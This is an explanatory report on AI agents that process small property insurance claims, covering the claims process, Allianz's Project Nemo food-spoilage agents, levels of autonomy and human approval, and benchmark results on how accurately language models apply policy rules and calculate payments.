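# AI agents that process small property insurance claims: how they work, how they are overseen and what the evidence shows

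## How a small property claim is handled, and what AI agents change

A property insurance claim is a policyholder's request for payment after a home or its contents are lost or damaged. Buildings insurance covers the structure, contents insurance covers the possessions inside, and many policies combine the two. An adjuster, or claims handler, investigates the claim, decides whether the policy covers it and sets the payment. Insurers have recently begun to use AI agents for parts of this work. These are programs built on a language model that plan steps, use tools such as databases, and act on the results. Some insurers have started with small, frequent losses. Project Nemo, which the German insurer Allianz launched in Australia in July 2025, handles only claims for food that spoils in power cuts.

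### From first report to payment

In Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, an invented customer in Adelaide loses power for 20 hours in a storm, and 250 Australian dollars' worth of food goes bad. She reports it online. This report, the first notice of loss, opens the claim, and it should give the insurer the date, the address, what happened and what she lost. The Insurance Council of Australia's *General Insurance Code of Practice*, a voluntary industry code, obliges the insurer to explain its claims process to her, along with any waiting period and any sum she must bear herself. (The council sent a redraft of the code to the financial regulator on 22 October 2026; the details here come from the current version.)

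A claims handler then checks whether a policy was in force at that address on that date, and whether it was the right kind, since a buildings policy does not pay for food. In Australia, the policy's terms are in a general disclosure document and the customer's details are in a schedule, according to a fact sheet from the Financial Rights Legal Centre, which gives free legal advice on insurance.

The handler next establishes the cause, because two losses that look alike can have different causes, only one of which the policy covers. For example, the legal centre warns that a household without flood cover should check whether it still has cover for stormwater or rainwater runoff. For the food claim, the handler needs to know whether the power failed, for how long, and why, since food also spoils when an old freezer breaks down. The handler also reads the exclusions, which are policy terms that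 remove a cause or kind of loss from coverage. Insurers use the wear and tear exclusion heavily.

Meanwhile the customer has to prove her loss. How much evidence she needs depends on the nature and value of the claim. The legal centre lists receipts, bank statements, warranties, photographs and declarations from people who had seen the items. The Insurance Bureau of Canada says insurers there ask for a "proof of loss" form that lists the damaged or lost property. Few people keep receipts for food, so a list and a photograph may have to be enough for a small food claim. On a larger claim, the insurer sends someone to inspect the damage. The Australian code gives the insurer ten business days from receiving the claim to say what else it needs and, if necessary, to appoint a loss assessor or loss adjuster. The meaning of these titles varies by country. In Britain, according to the consumer organisation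 Which?, the insurer sends the loss adjuster, while a loss assessor helps the customer.

The adjuster or a screening program also has to check the claim for signs of fraud. This requires information from outside the claim, such as the customer's earlier claims. An investigator takes over the suspicious ones. When the screening flags an honest claim, which is called a false positive, one harm is that the decision can take longer. The code normally requires a decision within four months of the claim, but allows twelve where the insurer reasonably suspects fraud.

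If the claim passes these checks, the adjuster calculates the payment from the value of the loss and two figures in the policy. The excess, or deductible in the United States, is the part of the loss the customer bears. The limit is the most the policy will pay. The payment can also depend on the order in which the policy's wording applies these figures. On a loss of 700 dollars with an excess of 100 and a limit of 500, the customer gets 500 if the adjuster subtracts the excess before applying the limit, and 400 if the adjuster subtracts it afterwards.

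Once the insurer has all the information, it has ten business days to accept or deny the claim. If it denies the claim or pays only part, the code requires it to state in writing what it does not accept and why, and to tell the customer that she can ask for the information and expert reports behind the decision. A customer who disagrees complains to the insurer first. If that does not resolve the dispute, or the insurer does not respond within 30 days, she can take it to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), an ombudsman service.

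### Two errors, and who bears them

An insurer can make a mistake by paying more or less than it owes. Insurers call money paid beyond what the policy and the facts required "claims leakage". The insurer bears that loss at first, and its other customers may bear some of it later through their premiums. If the insurer wrongly refuses a claim or underpays it, only the claimant bears the loss.

The two errors also come to light differently. An insurer can audit its paid claims at any time, but a wrongful refusal tends to surface only if the customer objects. The General Insurance Code Governance Committee's *Many claims denied for wear and tear issues, subsequently overturned* (2023) reports that about 11,000 of the home claims denied in 2021–22 by the Australian insurers in its inquiry, or a quarter, led to complaints. The other 33,000 or so did not, and the complaint figures don't show how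 many of those denials were correct. The committee concluded that too many insurers were relying on maintenance or wear-and-tear exclusions, and many of those refusals were later overturned.

People are probably least likely to complain about small claims. The Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner's *Consider the value of a claim* advises people to consider paying for a repair themselves if it costs only slightly more than the deductible, and arguing over such a small sum is even less appealing. A low complaint rate on small claims is therefore weak evidence that the refusals were correct.

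Speed also matters to customers. In AFCA's *Annual Review 2022–23*, delay was the most common subject of general insurance complaints, with 7,953 (28% of the total), ahead of the amount paid (5,720) and refusals under exclusions or conditions (4,733). Only 1,565 complaints, across all subjects, were about home contents insurance.

### Why insurers began with small claims

Handling a claim costs money whatever the size of the loss. Suppose an hour of a claims handler's time costs an insurer 60 dollars. One hour on the spoiled food claim would cost the equivalent of 24% of a 250-dollar payment, while ten hours on a 60,000-dollar fire claim would cost 1% of the payment. These figures are invented, and Allianz publishes none for its food claims. Insurers track handling costs with the loss adjustment expense ratio, which is the cost of handling claims divided by earned premium, the premium for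 the part of the policy period that has already run. It is less certain than the marketing suggests that language models lower this ratio. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026), a report on a prototype that reads claim documents, lists cost reductions among the results that still need rigorous measurement.

ITC Europe, an insurance-technology events organiser, says in a webinar promotion that the old default was to pay claims below a threshold without checking them and send complex cases to experts. Paying without checking is cheap and fast, but the insurer accepts some leakage. If an AI agent makes it affordable to check every small claim, leakage should fall, but some customers whom the insurer would once have paid without question could be refused. For an insurer that used to pay without checking, automation can therefore shift the cost of errors from the insurer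 to its customers.

Storms also leave insurers short of staff. Allianz's *After the storm* reports an estimated 25,000 claims to the company after the low-pressure system Bernd hit Germany and Belgium in July 2021. No insurer keeps enough spare adjusters for such a week, so insurers send the staff they have to flooded houses first. Allianz says food spoilage claims in Australia could take four days or more for this reason. In *Canstar salutes Allianz's 'smart tech' for food spoilage claims*, Luke Whenman, Allianz's chief claims officer there, also links delays to spikes in claim volume.

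Claims for food spoiled in a power cut are simple because the insurer can get everything it needs without sending anyone to the house: the policy record, confirmation of the power cut and a plausible value for the food. But a small claim is not always easy to automate. A leaking roof may involve a similar sum and still require an inspection to tell storm damage from rot.

### Three generations of automation

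The oldest systems follow fixed rules. A programmer writes the conditions, for example that any claim under 100 dollars on an active policy goes to payment, and the computer applies them the same way every time. An auditor can read the rules and see why a claim passed. But these systems work only on fields that somebody has already filled in, such as a date or a cause code. They cannot interpret a customer's letter, and a case that no one foresaw either goes to a person or, worse, matches the wrong rule.

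Statistical models learn patterns from past claims and use them to score or categorize new ones. For example, they can estimate the likelihood of fraud or the cost of the damage in a photograph. They can pick up combinations of signs that no programmer would have thought to write down. But they do not work through the policy wording, so a score cannot establish that the policy covers the loss. A person or a fixed rule also has to act on the score before it affects the claim.

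*2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis* (Gaffney, 2023) shows how US home insurers used such models shortly before AI agents arrived. The survey, for the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance regulators, drew responses from 194 companies. Claims was the most common area of use, at 54%. Forty-four companies used models for triage (sorting claims by urgency or difficulty), 44 for subrogation (recovering the money from whoever caused the loss), and 36 to evaluate images. People still set nearly all the payments. Only two home insurers used models to determine the settlement amount, compared with 50 companies in the parallel survey of car insurers.

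Some insurers automated parts of claims assessment before modern language models existed. According to *LLMs and Agentic AI in Insurance Decision-Making* (Hill, Gong and colleagues, 2025), the Japanese life insurer Fukoku Mutual replaced as many as 30 claims assessors with an IBM Watson system. The system evaluated medical certificates and calculated payouts, but a person still signed off every claim.

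A language-model agent can read the customer's own account, the policy and an invoice, choose which record to look up next, and write out its reasons. In a common design described by Hill and colleagues, a central program splits the job into sub-tasks, passes them to specialised agents and combines their results. These agents have different weaknesses from older systems. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit rating agency for insurers, warned in a talk recorded in minutes in NAIC (2026) that generated text can sound confident when it is wrong, and that an agent's error can trigger further errors and spread through a workflow before a person can intervene. He also said that agentic AI in insurance was still mostly in early pilots, largely in low-stakes roles such as answering frequently asked questions.

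*InsClaimBench* (2026), a benchmark from researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities, tests language models on 3,780 motor, property and health claims, 1,250 of them property. It divides each claim into the stages above (eligibility, event and cause, coverage and exclusions, and amount) and each stage into true-or-false questions. The best of six models answered 95.48% of the questions correctly, but no model got every question right on more than 36.90% of claims. A claim has about 23 questions on average, so a model with 95.48% accuracy on each question would get all 23 right about 35% of the time if its errors were independent.

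Simple claims involve fewer questions, so a model is more likely to get them all right. With five questions, the same accuracy on each and independent errors, it would do so about 79% of the time, which is still far from good enough to leave it unattended. When the models decided directly whether to pay, they were right in 74% to 80% of cases, compared with about 97% for four human experts on a sample. These figures don't show how often any working system would err, because a language model wrote the benchmark's claim files and the tested models worked from text alone, without an insurer's databases.

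In practice, insurers use the generations of technology together. An agent can call a statistical fraud score as one of its tools, and a fixed rule can cap what the agent may pay.

### Four degrees of autonomy

An insurer can let the same system decide more or less. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and treats it as the developer's choice, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult someone before each action. The paper names its five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for the remote control of undersea equipment.

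The scale does not fit claims well. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which in an online claim could be the customer, while the person who approves the outcome works for the insurer. The scale also does not separate paying a claim from refusing it. That distinction matters most in claims because a wrong payment harms the insurer, while a wrong refusal harms the customer. A scale with four degrees fits claims better.

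| Degree | What the system does | What a person decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| File preparation | Gathers and summarises documents, points out gaps, drafts letters | Coverage, amount and outcome |
| Recommendation | Proposes an outcome and an amount | Whether to approve or change each proposal before it takes effect |
| Automatic payment | Pays claims that pass its checks and sends the rest to a person | Every refusal |
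| Full automation | Pays and refuses | Nothing on the individual claim, unless the customer complains |

A partial payment counts as a refusal of the remainder, and the Australian code requires written reasons for both. Under automatic payment, a person must therefore also decide every reduction. A system with this limit can still delay an honest customer by sending her claim to a queue (escalation), but it cannot wrongly refuse her on its own. The early instant payments of the US insurer Lemonade are examples of both automatic payment and straight-through processing, in which a claim goes from report to payment with no human decision.

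With a "human in the loop", a person must approve a decision, or can change it, before it takes effect. The term usually means that the AI recommends a decision to that person. Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, built a narrow example for product warranty claims. Their model reads the description of a fault and recommends a corrective action, to help the adjuster decide faster.

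Companies often use the word "autonomous" for systems at the two lower degrees. Allianz says its Insurance Copilot, which began with Austrian motor claims in 2024 and now handles property claims too, works by "autonomously selecting the right tools", but the claims handler still decides coverage and payment. Allianz also describes the agents in Project Nemo as able to plan and decide independently, while Maria Janssen, a senior executive at Allianz Services, says of the same system, "By design, payout decisions are never automated." These statements are compatible if the agents choose the steps and a person decides the payout, but a reader who notices only the first statement will place the system two degrees too high.

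The wider field's vocabulary encourages this. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no standard definition of an agent, and the two company definitions they compare differ on this point. Anthropic defines an agent by whether the language model directs its own process and use of tools, while OpenAI defines it by whether the system accomplishes the task independently. Software that chooses its own database queries and then waits for a signature fits Anthropic's definition well but OpenAI's only loosely.

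US regulators distinguish between models that support, augment or automate a decision, but they have had trouble defining these terms. The minutes in NAIC (2025) record that an industry representative asked for definitions of all three and was told that the working group was looking for suggestions. A draft questionnaire that the regulators discussed in August 2026 counts any model that augments or automates decisions about consumers as having direct consumer impact, so an insurer could not avoid that classification by having a person sign off at the end. Coverager, a trade publication, adds that one claims system may fall into more than one of these categories. The same product might pay a food claim by itself but only assemble the file for a leaking roof, so its autonomy has to be assessed separately for each decision.

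## Allianz's food-spoilage system, agent by agent

Project Nemo divides a food-spoilage claim among seven AI agents and then passes it to a person. Allianz's fullest account of the system is its November 2025 article about an Adelaide customer it calls Laura, who had 250 Australian dollars' worth of spoiled food. Allianz describes each agent in about a sentence and doesn't name the language model behind the agents or the records they consult, so the inputs and likely failures in this table are inferences from each agent's task.

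| Agent | Input (inferred) | Output (according to Allianz) | Likely failure (inferred) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner | The online claim | Starts the workflow and later receives the payout amount | Treats a broken freezer as a storm loss |
| Cyber | The other agents' requests for data | Oversight of data security | Blocks a record that the claim needs, or exposes one that it doesn't |
| Coverage | Policy record and wording | Whether the policy covers food spoiled in severe weather | Misses an exclusion |
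| Weather | Address, date and weather records | Whether a weather event matches the claim | Finds a storm but not whether the house lost power |
| Fraud | The claim, and perhaps earlier claims | Any signs of fraud | Flags an honest claim or misses a false one |
| Payout | List of food, limit and excess | The amount to pay | Applies the wrong excess or accepts an implausible value |
| Audit | The other agents' outputs | A summary of their decisions for the human reviewer | Leaves out a doubt that the reviewer needed to see |

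### Following Laura's claim

The planner agent starts the workflow when Laura files her claim. Allianz doesn't say whether the checks that follow run one after another. The coverage, weather and fraud agents could probably work at the same time, since none of them obviously needs another's result. But the payout agent can't use the right limit and excess until the system has identified which part of the policy applies.

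The coverage agent verifies that Laura's policy covers food spoilage in severe weather. Cover can also depend on why the power failed. TIO, an Australian insurer that Allianz owns, excludes food losses under its premium home policies if someone switches off the supply, if a power authority cuts it deliberately, or if a strike causes the loss. If the power company shut down Laura's street to repair a storm-damaged line, an exclusion like TIO's might still apply, and an agent that checked only for food cover and bad weather would miss it.

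The weather agent then confirms that a weather event matches the claim. Records of a storm over Adelaide don't show whether Laura's house lost power, or for how long. Finder, a comparison site, lists the energy provider's confirmation of a power cut separately from a weather bureau record, but Allianz mentions no check with the power company. The agent could also cause trouble for an honest customer whose power goes out because a transformer fails on a calm evening. It would find no storm, yet the policy described in Suncorp's *Food and medication spoilage* can cover food when the public supply fails to reach the house.

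Allianz says the fraud agent checks for signs of fraud but does not name the signs. Emerj's *Artificial Intelligence at Allianz Two Use Cases* adds that this agent uses machine learning to find statistical anomalies and that the weather agent queries meteorological databases. Emerj credits its list of agents to Allianz's article, which contains neither detail, so both are best treated as plausible guesses.

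The payout agent sets the amount and reports it to the planner. The sum is simple, but the agent could still get the excess wrong. Suncorp, for example, charges no excess on food claims. If Laura's policy had the same term, an agent that wrongly deducted an ordinary 200-dollar excess would offer her 50 dollars rather than 250.

Finally, the audit agent reviews the process, summarizes the other agents' decisions and passes the summary to a person, who decides on the payment. A line such as "weather event confirmed" could lead a hurried reviewer to think someone had confirmed the power cut too. The reviewer can check this only in the underlying records, and Allianz doesn't say whether the reviewer sees them alongside the summary.

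### What splitting the work gains

One advantage of separate agents is that each can have its own permissions. The weather agent needs Laura's address and the date of the loss, but not her bank details or her earlier claims. If someone manipulates that agent, it can leak or misuse only what it has access to. This works only if ordinary access controls enforce the limits, because a language model that is told not to open a file can still open it. Allianz has not published the permissions of Nemo's agents.

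Separate outputs also make the record easier to read. If Laura receives 50 dollars, an auditor can see whether the coverage agent picked the wrong part of the policy or the payout agent misapplied the right one. Developers can test each agent on its own, for example by giving the weather agent a few hundred addresses and dates with known answers. Allianz describes Nemo as modular and says it can adapt the agents to other products and countries. A system for delayed flights would need flight records instead of weather records, but could keep much of the rest.

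Errors still accumulate when the work is split among agents, as they did across the questions in *InsClaimBench*. In Nemo, four agents make findings about the claim itself (coverage, weather, fraud and payout). If each were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all four would be right on about 81% of claims. The same would be true of a single agent that made all four findings with the same accuracy, but splitting the work adds handovers, each of which can lose information.

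Using several agents does not in itself provide independent judgment. Suppose the coverage agent misreads the policy on 5% of claims, and the audit agent rereads it with the same error rate. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.25% of claims. But if they run on the same language model, the same ambiguous clause may cause both to err. In the worst case, both are wrong on the full 5%, and the summary sent to the reviewer shows no discrepancy.

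Allianz's commercial insurance arm warns of a similar problem on a larger scale. According to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026), the insurer says in a report on AI losses that many AI systems share the same language models and training data, and that a small error rate can quickly turn into many serious problems. Allianz doesn't say whether Nemo's seven agents share a model. Using a different model for the audit would help somewhat, but models trained on similar text can still make similar mistakes.

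Outside evidence, such as a power company's record of the outage, would be a stronger check because it doesn't depend on how a language model reads Laura's claim. Ordinary code can check the payout sum exactly. The audit agent would also be more useful if it read the policy and the original records. If it sees only the other agents' conclusions, it can detect conflicts between them but has little chance of detecting errors when the conclusions are consistent.

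### The published results

Allianz reports that Nemo takes less than five minutes from the filing of a claim to the final human review, and that it cuts processing and settlement time by 80%. The company also says it put the system into operation in under 100 days, but this figure does not show how long it spent on testing.

The five minutes end before the human review, so Laura waits longer than that for her money. Allianz says claims under 500 dollars take one day or even a few hours to process in full. If a claim takes six hours, the agents' five minutes are just over 1% of the total, and most of the rest is presumably time in a queue.

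Queues probably also explain much of the old delay, since claims teams dealt with larger losses from the same disaster first. An insurer could shorten that wait without any AI by giving a few employees only food claims to handle. Allianz could measure how much of the improvement comes from the agents by randomly assigning half the food claims from one storm to Nemo and half to such a team. It has published no such comparison.

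Accounts also differ on how long claims took before Nemo. In November 2025 the figure was "four days or more". In March 2026, Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* put it at around seven days, which Nemo had reduced to less than one. The two starting figures are compatible, but an 80% cut would reduce a four-day wait to about 19 hours and a seven-day wait to about 34. Getting from seven days to less than one takes a cut of more than 85%. The 80% may come from a different period or set of claims, and Allianz doesn't explain how it measured any of these times.

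The company has also described the 80% reduction both as achieved and as potential. In November 2025 Maria Janssen of Allianz Services said "we're achieving" it. In April 2026, Allianz Australia (2026) wrote that the system "has the potential to reduce" average times by around 80%, and that the group had "piloted" it in Australia. Insurance News' *AI trial provides blueprint for future, Allianz says* likewise calls it a trial. The April statement announced an innovation award from Canstar, an Australian comparison service, which judged entries on uniqueness, impact and value for customers, so the award isn't an independent test of Nemo's accuracy.

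### Who approves the payment

Allianz's description of human oversight also changed. In November 2025, it said that a person made every payout decision. In March 2026, it said that "potential rejections" go to experienced claims handlers and that employees learn to interpret and challenge the AI's recommendations. It didn't say who approves a claim when the agents find nothing wrong. If people now see only the potential rejections, Nemo has moved from recommending payments to making them automatically.

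Some evidence suggests that only the wording changed. Staff can challenge a recommendation only if they see it, and sending refusals to *experienced* handlers may mean that less experienced colleagues still approve routine payments. Five days after the March account, Allianz's *The Top 10 Questions and Answers* stated that employees "remain the final decisionmakers" in all the company's uses of AI. The same document calls Allianz's German pet insurance claims "fully automated", but says only that the seven agents "accelerate" food claims.

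However, that general assurance doesn't mean that a person approves each payment, because it also covers the pet claims, which Allianz pays automatically while staff check a sample. In the March account, Allianz defines human-in-the-loop oversight as people monitoring an AI system and being able to intervene or correct outcomes. According to Insurtech Insights' *Allianz Partners Launches New AI-Enhanced Claims Portal*, the group's travel and assistance business, Allianz Partners, was also introducing AI in 2024 that pays certain claims automatically, while only people deny them.

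Allianz has changed its wording, but nothing it has published establishes that its practice changed. The March account more likely describes an additional step for refusals, but Allianz does not repeat in its 2026 statements about Nemo the promise that payout decisions are never automated. The company could settle the question by publishing the share of food claims it pays without individual approval.

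Australian privacy law may lead Allianz to disclose more about the system. *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says that from 10 December 2026 privacy policies must include key details about automated decisions. A copy of Allianz Australia's *Privacy Policy* on a website for broker referrals mentions neither AI nor automated decisions.

### Missing figures and further uses

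Allianz has not published the number of claims Nemo has handled. It says the system makes it possible to process "thousands of simple claims", which is a statement about capability. The company's size doesn't help much in estimating the number. Allianz Australia reports more than 1 million home insurance customers and over 1.5 billion dollars in home claims paid in 2025, and 10,000 food claims of 250 dollars each would be less than 0.2% of that sum.

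The number of claims limits what a good record can prove. If a careful check of 100 claims found no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. With no errors in 10,000 claims, the upper limit would be about 0.03%.

Allianz also gives no error rate, override rate (the share of recommendations that reviewers change) or refusal rate for Nemo. It probably has the data for some of these, since its dashboards compare the AI's outputs with the outcomes of claims. But the dashboards measure agreement rather than accuracy, so they would record a match if the agents wrongly recommended refusing Laura's claim and the reviewer agreed. Comparing refusal rates for similar storms before and after the launch would help show whether Allianz now turns down customers it would once have paid.

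It is unclear how strictly the 500-dollar limit applies. In November 2025 Allianz called 500 dollars a threshold for these claims, but according to the March account, customers ask for that amount or less in 95% of cases. Neither account covers how Allianz handles the remaining 5%.

Allianz does not appear to have published new measurements since March 2026 or extended Nemo to another type of claim. In November 2025 it was exploring travel delays, simple motor claims and property damage assessments. In January 2026 it announced a partnership with the AI company Anthropic that includes developing agents for motor and health claims, but it doesn't present them as extensions of Nemo. Insurance News reports that Allianz's chief executive, Oliver Bäte, also wants AI to relieve bottlenecks such as the surge in claims after a hailstorm. That would be harder than handling food spoilage, because a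 weather record can confirm the hail but not the condition of the roof before the storm.

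## Checking coverage and calculating the payment

Allianz has published no error rate for the two Nemo agents that check coverage and set the amount. The best public evidence on these steps comes from benchmarks, which are sets of test problems with known answers. *InsClaimBench* is the most useful of these because it follows a claim through to the sum the insurer owes. It also splits a claim into true-or-false rules, which show what an agent has to get right on a food claim.

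### From policy wording to rules

One clause often contains several conditions. A disclosure clause, for example, lets the insurer refuse a claim if the customer withheld information when she bought the policy. *InsClaimBench* splits such a clause into separate questions: whether she told the truth, whether she left something out intentionally or through gross negligence, whether the omission affected the insurer's decision to cover her, and whether the insurer already knew. An adjuster who stops after the first question may refuse a claim that the insurer has to pay.

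Claims experts and language models extracted the benchmark's rules from policy terms, insurance law and the experts' own knowledge. The experts then wrote the logic that combines the answers. They joined the conditions for cover with "and", so a claim fails if any condition is not met. An exclusion blocks payment only if the excluded circumstance occurred and has the required connection with the loss, the exclusion is legally effective, and no exception restores the cover. The experts joined multiple exclusions with "or", because any one of them can block payment.

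Language models sometimes get connecting words such as "and" and "or" wrong. In *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning*, Kant, Nabi and colleagues (2025) asked models to translate health insurance policies into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. One policy excluded hospital stays that resulted from listed activities such as skydiving, and also excluded anyone aged 80 or over. In some trials, the model DeepSeek-R1 joined these exclusions with "and" instead of "or". An insurer running that code would refuse a claim for a skydiving injury only if the claimant was also at least 80.

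### A food claim worked through

In this invented example, Laura, the customer with 250 dollars' worth of spoiled food, has a policy that pays for household food that spoils when her home loses its public electricity supply for at least four hours. It excludes power cuts that the power company makes on purpose, unless the company was making storm damage safe. The excess is 100 dollars, the limit is 500 dollars, and the insurer subtracts the excess before applying the limit. This wording yields nine rules, and the table gives the answers for three versions of the same evening.

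| Rule | The storm brings down the line | The company cuts the power as a precaution | The company cuts the power to make a fallen line safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The policy was in force at this address | True | True | True |
| Laura is insured under it | True | True | True |
| Her home had no public supply for at least four hours | True | True | True |
| The loss of supply spoiled the food | True | True | True |
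| The food was for household use | True | True | True |
| The company cut the power on purpose | False | True | True |
| That cut caused the loss | False | True | True |
| The exclusion is legally effective | True | True | True |
| An exception restores the cover | False | False | True |
| **Result: the exclusion blocks payment** | No | Yes | No |
| **Payment** | 150 dollars | 0 | 150 dollars |

In the first version, Laura meets every condition for cover and the exclusion does not apply. The payment is the loss minus the excess, up to the limit of 500 dollars, so she receives 150 dollars (250 − 100). If the loss were smaller than the excess, she would receive nothing.

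The second version changes only the reason Laura's home lost power. That flips two answers, so the exclusion applies and the payment falls to zero. In the third version, the company had a different reason for cutting the power, so the exception applies and Laura's payment is 150 dollars again. A weather record could be the same in all three versions.

The order in which the insurer applies the excess and the limit matters only when the loss is above the limit. On a policy like this one, a payout agent that applied them in the wrong order would still pay the right amount almost every time, because 95% of Allianz's food claims are for 500 dollars or less. A test on typical claims would probably miss the fault.

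Other claims need longer calculations. In a medical example from *InsClaimBench*, the policy doesn't cover 2,000 yuan of a 24,000 yuan bill, and other compensation has already paid 10,000. That leaves 12,000. The policy pays half of the first 10,000 and all of the other 2,000, for a benefit of 7,000. If only 6,500 is left under the policy's limit, the benefit is 6,500. An advance payment reduces the final transfer but doesn't change the benefit. If the benefit is 7,000 and the insurer has already advanced 1,000, it sends 6,000.

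### How accurately models decide claims

To build the benchmark, the researchers had the model GPT-5.6-Sol write short scenes that each settle the answer to one rule, then combine them into complete claim files. The model then changed selected facts in each of 375 original claims to produce variants, for a total of 3,780 claims. The 1,250 property claims average 28 rules each, compared with about 23 across the whole set.

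Six models then judged the claims in separate requests. For each rule, a model received the claim file and the text of that rule. In other requests, it received the file without the rules, assessed three broader stages (eligibility, event and cause, coverage and exclusions) and decided whether to pay. If it chose to pay, it gave the amount in a further request.

| Model | Right decision, all claims | Right decision, property | Right decision and amount | Single rules right | All rules in a claim right | All rules right if errors were independent |
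| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 80.05% | 79.52% | 69.72% | 95.48% | 36.90% | 35% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 79.29% | 84.24% | 73.15% | 94.58% | 31.96% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 77.46% | 74.72% | 69.21% | 87.13% | 26.51% | 4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 76.64% | 73.52% | 64.88% | 91.85% | 26.43% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.19% | 78.40% | 64.26% | 89.31% | 14.68% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.23% | 72.16% | 47.54% | 91.48% | 15.03% | 13% |

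The last column is a calculation from the benchmark's figures. The other columns are the published results.

The column that combines decision and amount matters most to a customer, because an underpayment is a partial refusal. An amount counted as correct if it was within one unit of currency of the right answer, or within 0.01% on large sums. Kimi-K2.6 made the most correct decisions but came fifth when the amount also had to be correct. This drop comes entirely from claims it correctly approved, because a correct refusal automatically has the correct amount, zero.

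The published results do not separate wrongful payments from wrongful refusals, so they don't show whether a model's errors would mostly hurt the insurer or its customers.

Four claims experts independently judged a sample of about 10% of the claim families without seeing the answers. They made the right decision on 96.79% of claims and gave the right amount on 96.32%. They did much better than the models, but the comparison somewhat favours the experts because they had the rules and calculation formulas throughout, whereas the models decided whether to pay without the rule texts. The paper also doesn't report how the models did on the experts' sample alone.

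The experts judged 93.99% of individual rules correctly, slightly fewer than GPT-5.6-Sol, yet they got every rule right on 92.46% of claims. This is strange because their errors must have been concentrated in about 7.5% of the claims, with most of the rules in those claims misjudged. Perhaps an expert who misread a file at the start carried the mistake through, but the paper doesn't explain the pattern. The experts' decisions and amounts are a safer basis for comparison with the models than their rule-by-rule scores.

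### Why 95% accuracy on rules is not enough

The last column of the table above shows each model's accuracy on one rule raised to the power of 22.9, the average number of rules in a claim. For GPT-5.6-Sol, the predicted 35% is close to the actual 36.90%.

GPT-5.6-Sol's errors may not have been independent despite the close match, because two opposing effects could have cancelled out. A very hard rule lowers the share of flawless claims by spoiling many that would otherwise be right. The model misjudged one rule, about whether an expense falls under an exclusion, in 44% of property claims. If that rule applies to all 1,250 of them, it accounts for about 550 errors, or one in seven of the model's wrong answers. A group of very hard claims raises the share of flawless claims, because more of the errors fall in claims that already contain one.

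DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's errors clearly clustered in some claims. It got 87.13% of individual rules right. If its errors had been independent, about 4% of claims would have had no errors, or about 6% after allowing for the different numbers of rules in motor, property and health claims. The actual share was 26.51%. The model averaged about three errors per claim overall, so the claims with errors had about four each.

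When errors cluster in claims that an insurer can recognise in advance, the insurer can send those claims to a person and let the system handle the rest. For example, a person could review every claim in which the power company may have cut the supply deliberately. This sorting doesn't work if errors are spread evenly across claims, and the insurer then has to make every judgment more accurate.

For claims with only nine rules, like Laura's, GPT-5.6-Sol would get everything right about 66% of the time by the same calculation. A model would need about 99.9% accuracy on each rule to get everything right on 99% of such claims.

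A model can misjudge a rule and still make the right decision. About 60% of GPT-5.6-Sol's correct decisions were on claims where it had misjudged at least one rule. For example, if Laura's policy had lapsed before the storm, the model would be right to refuse her claim even if it misjudged the exclusion. GPT-5.6-Sol also made the wrong decision on about one in seven of the claims where it got every rule right.

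The models could contradict themselves because each question was a separate request, and they never had to base their decisions on their own answers about the rules. A model could give nine correct answers about Laura's claim and then contradict them when asked whether to pay. A good part of what *InsClaimBench* measures is disagreement between separate answers about the same file, although the paper describes it as reliability falling along a chain of decisions.

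All six models were least accurate on the event and its cause, getting 70.21% to 75.58% right, whereas the experts were most accurate at this stage, with 97.61%. However, errors at this stage were less likely to accompany a wrong decision. When GPT-5.6-Sol misjudged the event or its cause, its decision was wrong 42% of the time, compared with 63% when it misjudged eligibility and 59% for coverage and exclusions. For a food claim, the insurer can take the most basic eligibility facts from its own policy database instead of relying on a language model.

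### When one fact changes

The variants test whether a model notices that a changed fact should change the outcome, as it does between the first two versions of Laura's evening. There are 3,405 pairs of an original claim and a variant. Where the change should flip the answer to a rule, the models answered correctly for both versions 68.88% to 84.22% of the time. For the broader judgments on eligibility, cause and coverage, the range was 51.45% to 69.08%.

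In some of those failures, the model had also misjudged the original claim. But when a model had judged a stage of the original claim correctly and the new fact should have reversed that judgment, it still got the variant wrong in 28.57% to 39.98% of cases. In Laura's case, a model making this error would correctly find that the policy covers the damage when a storm caused it, then wrongly find that it still does when the cause is a deliberate cut, which the policy excludes. The same weakness could hurt a customer who sends new evidence after a refusal.

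Even when a model judged every changed rule correctly in both versions and calculated the original payment correctly, it gave the wrong amount for the variant in 8.69% to 18.89% of pairs, depending on the model. These errors include cases where the model changed a payment that should have stayed the same.

A model can also calculate the correct payment for the wrong reason. The researchers looked at pairs in which the model got both payments right and the payments were the same, but the judgment on at least one stage should have changed. Depending on the model, a changed stage was misjudged in 27.41% to 68.03% of these pairs, though each model had only 111 to 147 of them. Such errors still matter when a claim fails, because the Australian code entitles the customer to written reasons. If an insurer tells Laura that her policy excludes deliberate cuts when it had actually lapsed, she will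 dispute the wrong point.

Pairs like these are also useful for testing a system before release, since an insurer can write them from its own policies.

### How far the results apply to food claims

The results probably understate what a good food-claims system can do. The benchmark's claims are more complicated than Laura's, with two or three times as many rules, and the models had no policy database to query. The test left out the newest flagship models of autumn 2026, and three of the six models it covered come from lighter "Flash" product lines. A stronger model with tools should do better, but nobody has published results for one on these claims.

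Other features make the test easier than real work. The generated files contain the evidence needed to decide each rule, whereas a real customer may forget when the power went off or give two different times. The paper lists missing and conflicting evidence as a gap. Every rule in the benchmark is either true or false, while an adjuster often has to conclude that the evidence isn't yet enough to decide.

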